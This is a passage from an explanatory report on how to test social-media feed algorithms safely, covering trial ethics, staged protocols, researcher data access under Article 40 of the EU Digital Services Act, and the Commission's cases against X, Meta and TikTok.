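An average can hide serious harm to vulnerable users. If a change improves wellbeing by 1 point for 95% of people and reduces it by 19 points for the other 5%, the average effect is zero. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which groups to examine separately, such as people who already have symptoms of depression. Limiting a trial to adults protects children during the trial, but the results are weak evidence that the change is safe for a 14-year-old.

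Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues left a standard question about suicidal thoughts out of their depression survey for ethical reasons. Researchers who ask this question need to be ready to respond quickly to the answers, but without it they may miss the participants in greatest danger. A trial of a change that could affect mental health should include the question and have a clinician on call.

Some effects outlast the test. Gauthier and colleagues found that accounts people start following because of X's algorithm can stay in their feeds after the algorithm is turned off. Removing the browser extension used in a test does not undo these choices either. When a trial ends, researchers could give each participant a list of the accounts they started following during it, so they can drop any they no longer want.

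Other effects take months to appear. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, which is a good reason to run a trial for six months. But people drop out of long trials. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which makes the comparison more trustworthy, but some people may still have left because of harm. The new feed might upset some people in one group enough that they leave, while as many leave another group out of boredom. A short exit survey could help tell these reasons apart.

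### When the model makes mistakes

A model can also apply a good policy badly. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a classifier for nuance responded mostly to comment length, so the team removed it. The team also dropped classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexual content because they often flagged constructive posts. Another classifier, which identified political and social posts, agreed with human labels 89.3% of the time, so it would get about five posts wrong in a batch of 50. The team did not systematically validate the language model that judged whether posts would appeal to both parties.

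In a 2026 lecture on the project, Budak, one of its members, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties. Better scores would solve only part of the problem, because a classifier can correctly identify a post as rude without taking into account that the gardener's sister wrote it.

Ordinary code can catch some mistakes before anyone sees them. In *PCN-Rec*, Dixit (2026) asked a language model to choose films while following rules on variety and on including less popular titles. For all 551 users for whom a valid list was possible, the model's list broke at least one rule. Adding a program that checked each list and repaired the faulty ones raised the success rate to 98.5%, with a small loss in ranking quality. The 100% failure rate suggests the basic set-up was unusually weak, so the test is better evidence for adding checks than for how often language models fail. Such a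 program can count genres but can't tell whether a post labelled as hostile is a joke.

### Three safer places to test

| Setting | What it protects | What it fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Everyone, because no real person sees the new feed | Real people's reactions, except where the simulation's assumptions happen to be right |
| Browser extension with volunteers | Most people who have not agreed to take part | Mobile apps, creators' responses and retraining on a whole population's behaviour |
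| Open platform | Users who have not chosen the experimental feed, for the most part | The size, audience and commercial pressures of the largest platforms |

Simulations take few resources and can reveal obvious faults, such as a ranking that gradually fills every feed with posts from one source. But Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that simulations depend on strong assumptions that researchers often cannot test. In the simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues, for example, users rated whatever they picked at about 4 out of 5. The ratings varied so little that fewer than one in 2,000 would fall below 3, however bad the recommendation. This was reasonable for studying popularity bias, but it meant the simulation could not show that a new feed made users unhappy.

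Language models can make simulated users more flexible, and there is some evidence that they can predict how people respond to experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects but generally overstated their size. However, survey experiments usually measure an immediate response to a short text or question, which is much simpler than the response to six months with a different feed. The GPT-4o agents that Morosini and colleagues ran on X almost never followed anyone, so they would have missed any effect that depends on new follows.

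A model might also reproduce its designers' mistaken intuitions. Many people would expect a toxicity filter to improve mental health, and a language model trained on what people write might predict the same. A useful test would be to have models predict the results of trials such as this one before publication. Until models do this well, a good result in simulation can justify starting a small trial with people, but it shouldn't replace one.

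Browser extensions let researchers observe people on real platforms, but they can alter only part of the experience. The one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered only the first few dozen posts in a feed, because people would not wait for it to rank more, and it did not move photos or videos that had no text. The platform's algorithm also continues to learn from participants' clicks, so it may strengthen or counteract the intervention. A few thousand volunteers are too few to change what creators post or what the platform's shared model learns, so an extension cannot measure the full feedback loop that would follow if everyone got the change.

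On open platforms, researchers can run the whole ranking system themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, which lets anyone build a custom feed. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to a feed that was engagement-based, chronological or designed to reduce the influence of politically extreme accounts. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed.

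The researchers removed hate speech and adult content from the pool of posts and promised to explain the feeds fully at the end. Participants could then keep the feed they had been given. The peer review file for Brady's study shows that the team also submitted its plan to *Nature* before the study began, so independent reviewers could criticise the design while it could still be changed.

Bluesky gives people a chronological feed by default, so study participants who got the engagement-based one probably saw more outrage than they otherwise would have. Participants also had to log in twice a day and interact at least three times a week. These requirements help researchers measure a feed's effects, but someone who finds the feed upsetting has to leave the study to get a proper break. Bluesky is also much smaller than Facebook, and its users may respond differently.

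### A staged protocol

No single test setting is both safe and realistic, so it makes sense to use several in order and expose more people only as the evidence improves. The numbers below are examples, and a riskier change would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Who sees the change | What researchers need before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay old feeds | Only the staff who check the results | People agree with the model's labels, including on jokes, slang and posts by minority groups |
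| 2. Simulate | Nobody | The feed does not collapse onto a few topics or sources, even under pessimistic assumptions |
| 3. Pilot | 100 adult volunteers for two weeks | The off switch works, and interviews reveal no serious problems |
| 4. Randomised trial | Several thousand adult volunteers for six months | Every measure of harm stays within limits set in advance |
| 5. Follow up | Nobody, because the change is off | Surveys after one, three and six months find no lasting harm |
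| 6. Release gradually | 1% of users, then whole regions, with a way to opt out | Harm stays within the limits as creators respond and the model retrains |

Before stage 3, an ethics board should approve the consent form, the measures of harm and the rules for stopping. The measures should include outcomes the intervention is meant to improve and others it might worsen. For a toxicity filter, these could be anxiety, depression, loneliness, bad experiences on the platform and the hostility of participants' own posts.

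The pilot can find technical faults and severe reactions, but it is too small to establish that the change is safe. Suppose 30% of people normally have at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, and the change raises this to 42%, about the same increase as in the toxicity trial. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect that increase less than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 250 people in each group, and an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 4 percentage points would require about 2,100 in each group.

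The trial needs stopping rules for individuals and for whole groups. A participant whose depression score rises sharply could get their old feed back at once, and an offer of support. For groups, the researchers could stop a version if the share of people with moderate symptoms is clearly higher than in the control group. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Even if the change does nothing, five checks at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold at early checks, as medical trials often do. They might still accept more false alarms about harm than about benefits, because missing a real harm is usually worse than abandoning a useful change.

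People who did not design the intervention should make these decisions. Medical trials often have an independent board that reviews each group's results during the trial and can recommend ending it. A feed trial could use a similar board, with at least one expert in mental health and one in statistics. The board should also approve any change to the model that could increase the risk. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, one team raised the minimum share of political and social posts from 15% to 20%, then lowered it nine days later. The team followed good practice by recording the date of each change, but a board could have considered the increase before it took effect.

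Gradual release is necessary because a trial with volunteers cannot reproduce the effects of giving the change to a whole population. Ordinary A/B tests can also miss these wider effects, so the platform should compare whole regions where possible and keep measuring after the last stage of the release.

### Different rules for researchers and platforms

Academics may object that these rules would slow down the people trying to make feeds safer, while platforms keep running the hundreds of weekly tests that Thorburn and colleagues describe, relying only on their terms of service for consent. Martin Saveski, who worked on the X trial, told Scientific American that "only the platforms have had the power to shape and understand these algorithms".

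The objection is right that treating platforms' tests differently from researchers' is hard to justify. A change to a feed carries the same risk whoever makes it, and a platform's test may affect far more people. Piccardi and colleagues defend their own trial partly by noting that platforms already rerank people's feeds. This is a reasonable defence of pushing hostile posts down, but a weaker one of the experiment that added them, which made people angrier than they would otherwise have been.

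But looser rules for academics would not protect users from platforms' tests, and could lead to more experiments like the one on Reddit. A better solution is to hold both to the same standard, with stricter requirements for riskier tests. Testing the colour of a button should need no special approval. A test should need independent review and measures of harm if it could plausibly affect people's mental health or political views, or if it involves children. Many of the hundreds of weekly tests are probably minor enough to be exempt.

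Requiring explicit consent for every test on a platform is hard because people who agree may differ from those who don't. For high-risk changes, a platform could recruit a standing panel of paid volunteers. For lower-risk changes, clear notice and an easy way to opt out might be enough.

If stricter rules required approval only for experiments, a company could avoid review by releasing an untested change to everyone at once. This would expose more people and leave no control group for detecting the harm. The duty to review should therefore apply to any risky change, whether or not the company calls it an experiment.

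## Legal access to data for outside researchers

Outsiders can check a platform's account of a risky change only if they can see its records. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), they can ask a national regulator to demand non-public data on their behalf, which could include records of what the platform showed each user.

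By September 2026, researchers had found large gaps in the public data, and regulators had apparently not approved any request for non-public data. Neither type of access lets researchers change a feed to see how people respond.

### The two routes

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
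| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Timing | Without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible | A decision within 80 working days, unless the regulator needs longer |
| Publishing the results | No special duty | Researchers must make their results available free of charge |

Under both routes, the research must concern a systemic risk. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and mental wellbeing. A study of whether a feed promotes angry political posts before an election would probably qualify, but a study of why the gardener sees so many tomato videos would not.

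Researchers must also disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what their study needs. They must be independent of commercial interests, and *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, warns that disclosing such interests is not enough. For access to non-public data, a "research organisation" can include a civil society group that does scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

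If a platform refuses a request for public data, researchers can complain to a regulator or to the European Commission. The Commission uses complaints to look for systematic breaches and does not rule on individual cases.

### From application to delivery

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. It is a *delegated act*, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under a power in the main law. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October.

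Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants records from TikTok, which has its EU base in Ireland. The team applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator decides either way, but it encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own country's regulator because it expects many applications. A team that also wants Instagram's records must apply separately.

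If the team meets the conditions, the regulator sends TikTok a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that specifies the data, the method of access, and when access begins and ends.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send a reasoned request | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Regulator | 15 days |
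| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and start | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Regulator and platform, and the researchers if invited | 40 working days at most |

A request that goes through every step could take almost eight months, even if everyone meets the standard deadlines. However, the regulator can decline mediation, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

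A platform can ask the regulator to amend a data request on two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data, perhaps because the data do not exist or because encryption prevents the company from reading them. The second is that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator must then consider how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the access conditions already reduce it. Commercial concerns can justify a more secure method of access but do not automatically justify a refusal.

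The regulator also chooses how the team receives the data. TikTok might transfer files, or the team might have to work in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system where researchers can use the data but not copy it out. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. TikTok must supply the documents the team needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. It cannot ban standard analysis software unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

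The team may use the data only for the approved project and may not show them to other researchers, including peer reviewers. Anyone who joins the team later needs a new application.

### Exposure logs, model versions and past experiments

Under Coimisiún na Meán's guide, researchers can request any type of data that meets the conditions. Two of the examples in the introduction to the European Commission's delegated act are especially relevant to feedback loops. One is individual histories of what people saw and how they engaged with it. The other is data from pre-launch tests of new features, including A/B test results.

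The list also covers data used to personalise recommendations, but it does not mention model versions, and it mentions changelogs only for content moderation. Researchers could argue that they cannot make sense of an exposure log without knowing which model produced each recommendation, and that the platform must therefore supply the version history as supporting documentation. This is a reasonable argument, but the examples only guide how regulators interpret the law and do not guarantee access.

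Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. That reading is hard to defend for exposure histories, because the Commission's list explicitly includes records about individuals, but easier for a trained model or source code, which a company could describe as software. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* interprets the term more broadly and holds that the non-public route covers personal recommendation histories and internal documentation.

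Researchers also have to work out what data a platform has. Each platform must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, though they may also ask for data that isn't listed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described these catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

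### A request designed to detect a loop

Suppose the Dutch team wants to know whether retraining makes a feed show people more and more angry political posts. The team asks for a year of records on 10,000 randomly chosen adults in the EU, with codes in place of their names.

| Record | What it would help to show | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Every post each person saw, with its position and the time | Whether the feed changed | Appears allowed, because the Commission lists exposure histories |
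| Each person's clicks, replies, follows and watch time | How people responded to the change | Appears allowed, because the Commission lists engagement histories |
| The model version behind each recommendation, and the date of each retraining | Whether the feed changed after the model learned from those responses | Open to dispute, because the list does not mention model versions |
| Changes to ranking weights and filters | Whether staff, rather than retraining, changed the feed | Open to dispute, because the list mentions changelogs only for moderation |
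| Posts the system considered but did not show, with their scores | Whether the change came from retrieval or ranking | Open to dispute, and the platform may not have kept them |
| Past A/B tests, including who was in which group | Whether a random change to the feed altered later behaviour | Appears allowed for results, less certain for individual assignments |
| The trained models from before and after each retraining | How each version would rank the same posts | Open to dispute, because "data" has no definition and the platform could cite trade secrets |
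| A new experiment that freezes the model for a random group | How much of the change came from retraining | Excluded, because Article 40 covers access to data, not new experiments |

The third row matters most for linking the records, because without the retraining dates the team can't tell whether retraining explains a change in the feed. Suppose the share of angry posts rises by 2 percentage points in one week, 1.6 in the next and 1.28 in the third. Weekly retraining with a loop gain of 0.8 would produce this pattern. But if the platform retrained its model only once in those three weeks, the pattern must have another cause, such as an election campaign.

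Past A/B tests would provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they could miss most of a feedback loop's effect if data from both groups trained the same model. The team should therefore ask for data from tests that trained a separate model for each group, or from groups that stayed on an old system for months. If the platform never ran such a test, it can truthfully reply that the data do not exist.

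Researchers cannot use an Article 40 request to make a platform change a weight, delay an update or show a random group of users a different feed. A company can therefore avoid awkward findings by not running the experiments that would produce them.

If a platform launched a new ranking model in Spain a month before Portugal, researchers could use exposure logs from both countries to make a rough comparison of the new model with the old one. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised test, because the countries differ and clicks from both may train the same model.

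A team could also use a browser extension to run its own trial on volunteers, then request the platform's records for them. The delegated act allows for researchers combining platform data with data from other sources. With the volunteers' consent, the team could see how the platform's own recommendations responded to a change the team had assigned at random, though not how they would respond if every user got the change.

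### What the public interfaces leave out

Many platforms provide public data through a *research interface*, a tool that lets approved researchers search posts and download information about them. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared what two of these interfaces returned with what simulated accounts had been shown.

Bekavac and Mayer used one account to record TikTok's For You feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and another to record Instagram's Explore feed for about seven weeks around the German election of February 2025. They collected more than 4,000 posts, along with all the information the platforms sent to the browser. Both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts, so the researchers treated everything in them as public. They then looked for the same posts in TikTok's Research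 API and the Meta Content Library.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Types of information about a post that researchers could retrieve | 17% | 42% |

The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date because it reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The latest threshold would exclude only 2.47% of the posts in the sample, though other restrictions could remove some of the rest. These changes greatly improved coverage, but they also show how much a platform can change the evidence available to researchers by redefining "public".

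The figures for information about posts also need careful interpretation. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, for which the browser received 236 fields and the interface provided 100. The TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison, in July 2023. Many of the missing fields may be unimportant, but the names of some suggest that they record fact-checking labels, AI-content detection or limits on sharing. Without these fields, researchers may be unable to tell whether a post spread slowly because people ignored it or because the platform limited its reach.

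Deleted posts create another gap. On 17 February 2025, 17.7% of the TikTok posts were no longer available, and by 4 March, 23.3% were gone. At each check, between 7.0% and 9.6% of the missing posts had passed a million plays. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that has disappeared from the interface. This rule protects people who change their minds about a post, but it removes evidence about harmful posts that the platform took down. Instagram Stories and livestreams usually disappear before the interfaces can include them.

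The audit used only one account per platform, both focused on politics, so it cannot show what share of all posts is missing. But it is good evidence that the interfaces omit material that platforms recommend to people, and that the omissions are not random.

Even a complete set of public posts would not reveal a feedback loop, because it would not show which posts a platform recommended to each person. Download quotas are also far too small. If each person saw 250 posts a day, the Dutch team's request would cover about 900 million exposures in a year. TikTok's interface allows 100,000 records a day, so downloading 900 million would take about 25 years.

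### Applications for non-public data

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first researchers to apply for non-public data. With a colleague, they wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026.

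The application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved their status or their independence from commercial interests, shown that they could keep the data secure, or adequately justified the data and period they requested. They also had not explained what they could publish without exposing personal data. Two of them worked full time at universities, but they had sent proof in the wrong language. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish.

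Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and they prepared the application as if it were a grant proposal rather than a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. The advice is sensible but favours large universities that have such staff to spare.

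Their experience also suggests that feedback loops are hard to study under the law, which requires researchers to request no more data than they need. A loop is visible only in detailed records of many people over a long period, so a team would have to justify each month and each type of record. To justify the number of people, for example, it could start with a small request and use the results to calculate how many a full study needs.

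*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most sought data from social media platforms on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access.

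According to Bruns's summary of Weller's keynote on 16 September, regulators had approved none of the applications for non-public data. If so, platforms had still not delivered any of this data almost 11 months after the procedure began. A new system needs time, and some early applications were poor, but so far the procedure has contributed nothing to the evidence on feedback loops.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

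Platforms vary widely in how often they approve applications for access to public data. Bruns notes in another conference report that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers adequate access to public data. The others were its paid blue checkmark, which the Commission found deceptive, and its inadequate archive of advertisements.

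Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports the Commission's finding that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked independent access, including *scraping*, the automated copying of web pages. Under the decision, platforms cannot use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their location or affiliation, or ban scraping by contract.

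According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the decision first became public on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee posted a partly redacted copy and called it a secret censorship decision. The Commission published the 181-page text in May, according to *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (MLex, 2026).

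On 16 July, the European Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its researcher access, which *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes as an important step. X must state explicitly that its contracts do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check the results. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement", according to Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The Commission accepted it only after clarifying what X had to do.

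X has challenged the decision in court, and the United States has asked to intervene in the case. A challenge does not by itself suspend a Commission decision. The court's ruling could affect researchers studying any large platform, because the court may have to decide how far a company can restrict access to public data. The court is less likely to settle what counts as data under the non-public route.

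In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Both cases were apparently still open in May 2026, when the Commission listed only the fine against X and binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress as its results on researcher access.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Exposure logs can be revealing. The gardener's log might show a week of videos about depression, or a habit of pausing on one party's posts. Replacing the gardener's name with a code gives limited protection, because a neighbour who knew when the gardener had shared a few videos might recognise the record. Platforms can also cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

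European privacy law allows this kind of research under certain conditions. Under the European Commission's delegated act, platforms have a legal obligation to disclose data to vetted researchers, so they cannot refuse simply because the records are personal. Researchers need their own legal basis for using the data and must show that they have assessed the risks. The regulator can consult data protection authorities before deciding how to provide access.

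The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), finalised on 17 September 2026, have no chapter on researcher access, but they support the case for scrutiny. The board warns that recommending particular content to someone could count as an automated decision about that person under privacy law, notably if the consequences are serious. It also expects that platforms that identify systemic risks will in most cases need a formal assessment of the privacy risks.

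Some of the guidelines could make feedback loops harder to study. When a user chooses a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the board wants the platform to stop collecting data to profile that user. This protects privacy, but these users would make a useful comparison group, and the platform may have fewer records about them.

Secure environments can resolve much of the conflict over privacy. The Dutch team needs to know that a person saw 12 angry political posts on Monday and replied to 3, but it does not need the person's name or private messages. The platform could replace most post text with topic labels, and the team could export only averages for large groups. The labels would need checking, since a bad classifier could create a false feedback loop in the data or hide a real one.

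These protections make the results harder to verify. Peer reviewers cannot see the data, and a second team would need its own approval to repeat the analysis. If the platform operates the environment, it also holds the records of what researchers did there and might learn what they were about to publish. The delegated act permits a third party to run the environment instead, which seems better for research that might embarrass the platform.

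Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to releasing exposure logs than to releasing trained models. A competitor could copy a model, but would learn much less about how to build one from a sample of what 10,000 people saw. Platforms' claims that their data is sensitive also deserve some scepticism because, as Weller pointed out, the same companies regularly sell data. Security concerns are strongest for exact spam thresholds, which researchers could often do without when studying a feedback loop.

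### The UK and the US

British researchers have less legal support. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create an access scheme through further regulations, but the power does not itself give researchers any data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that access has shrunk just as governments need evidence on whether new protections work. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle the following year. The British government expects Meta to extend new US protections for teenagers to the UK, but outsiders would need data to tell whether these help. (Boutopoulou works for a publicly funded taskforce on access to platform data.)

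The US has no federal equivalent of Article 40, so American researchers depend mainly on companies' cooperation, volunteers and what they can collect themselves. They can also apply under the DSA, because vetted researchers do not have to be based in the EU. But their research must concern risks in the EU, so a study of how a feed affects American voters alone would not qualify.

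## Risk assessments, outside audits and enforcement

While researchers wait for platforms' internal records, most official information about a feed's risks comes from the platform, an auditor it pays and the European Commission. Each has a separate job under the DSA.

| Job | Who does it | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks and reduce them (Articles 34 and 35) | The platform | At least once a year, and before launching features likely to affect those risks | A risk assessment report |
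| Check the platform's compliance (Article 37) | An independent auditor that the platform hires | At least once a year | An opinion on each obligation, with recommendations if it isn't positive |
| Investigate and punish breaches | The Commission | When it suspects a breach | Preliminary findings, then possibly a final decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

A platform with a good audit can still be investigated. The DSA also covers far more than the best-known social networks. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large online platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

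Three other duties apply directly to recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders, and any options for changing them, in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 40 requires these platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to regulators who ask. The gardener could therefore find out that watch time affects the feed and switch to one that ignores past viewing, but the platform does not have to publish how much watch time counts.

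### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA by failing to deal properly with "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that can harm people through repetition. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This loop can run within a single account, whether or not TikTok retrains its model on everyone's behaviour.

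The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards do not work well enough. The main safeguard is *dispersion*, which spaces out videos on certain themes. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission found that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

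Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, lists the changes the Commission has in mind. TikTok could rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a large change, since Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video influenced TikTok's feed more than any other action they tested. Dropping it would not remove every rabbit hole, because someone who likes sad videos could still get more of them.

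A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the company gives users direct and intuitive control.

The finding builds on another from February. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. Gizmodo reported that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". The two problems probably make each other worse, because autoplay gives the recommender more viewing to learn from, and a feed that matches someone's mood may keep them watching.

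Both findings are still only accusations. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the national regulators before it decides. A case can also end without a fine, as it did in December 2025, when TikTok settled a dispute about its advertising archive by making binding commitments.

The Commission has ruled on a company's assessment of its recommender in at least one final decision, which fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* quotes the Commission as saying that AliExpress "inadequately assessed" how its recommender and advertising systems made the problem worse, and that its assessment lacked quantitative metrics. The harm is very different from the one alleged at TikTok, but the decision suggests that descriptions alone don't satisfy Article 34.

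### What the public evidence shows about cause

The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or failed to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against it. It does not have to prove that TikTok made anyone depressed, so the November finding is not official proof of psychological harm.

Commission officials told journalists that they had spent two and a half years building their methods. They obtained internal documents and studied roughly 20,000 videos with help from mental health specialists and system designers. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests, which is reasonable but prevents other researchers from repeating them. The Commission's public summary includes no estimate of how much the feed changes people's behaviour or mood.

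The evidence that feeds respond to behaviour is much better than the evidence about how the narrower feed then affects people. For instance, Le and colleagues' simulated account soon received more sad videos, but a simulated account can't be used to measure whether those videos make a viewer sadder.

TikTok may hold better evidence. In August 2026 two US senators wrote to the company about an internal experiment that had left some users without its protection against repetitive content. These users included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. Martin puts this control group at about 10% of TikTok's users. The letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office, cites an internal review of the 7,563 videos Nasca viewed in his last two weeks. The review reportedly found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in 73% of them.

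His history shows what TikTok recommended without the safeguard, but not what he would have seen with it, or whether that would have saved him. If TikTok gave the safeguard to a random selection of users, comparing them with the rest would show how much it changed people's feeds. The comparison would show effects on wellbeing only if TikTok had measured that too. And if both groups' behaviour trained the same model, any effect that came through retraining would reach both groups, so the comparison would partly miss it.

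### What TikTok measured in its own assessment

TikTok discusses the feedback loop in its 2025 risk assessment under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. However, the evidence that TikTok's safeguards work is weak.

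| What TikTok reports | Figure or description | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of similar videos | No published limit on repetition | The limit, and matching feeds with dispersion on and off |
| Hashtag and keyword filters | 2,619,937 EU users had filters by March 2025 | How much unwanted content those users still saw |
| Videos removed after user reports, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 | 20,766 for suicide and self-harm, 57,325 for dangerous activities and challenges | Data on videos that TikTok allows, since those make up the rabbit holes |
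| Risk from online engagement | "Medium-High" before safeguards, "Medium" after | The calculation behind each rating |

The removal figures are a particularly poor test of dispersion, because TikTok removes videos that break its rules and dispersion applies to the videos it leaves up. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager fifty permitted videos about loneliness in a row. The rating also covers several risks, including extended use and social comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement from "Medium-High" to "Medium" comes from dispersion.

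An outsider could use simulated accounts to measure how repetitive TikTok's feed is, but only TikTok can turn dispersion off to find out how repetitive the feed would be without it.

The 2026 reports contain similar figures on other subjects. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform, so the number is weak evidence of how well the labelling works.

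US lawsuits have shown that TikTok can measure its safeguards far more precisely than it does in its EU risk assessments. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares those assessments with internal documents released in court. TikTok's head of research and development reportedly said the company could accept a 5% drop in minors' and heavy users' time on the app from screen-time tools. The top tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% drop would be about 12 minutes for someone at that threshold. An A/B test reportedly found that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

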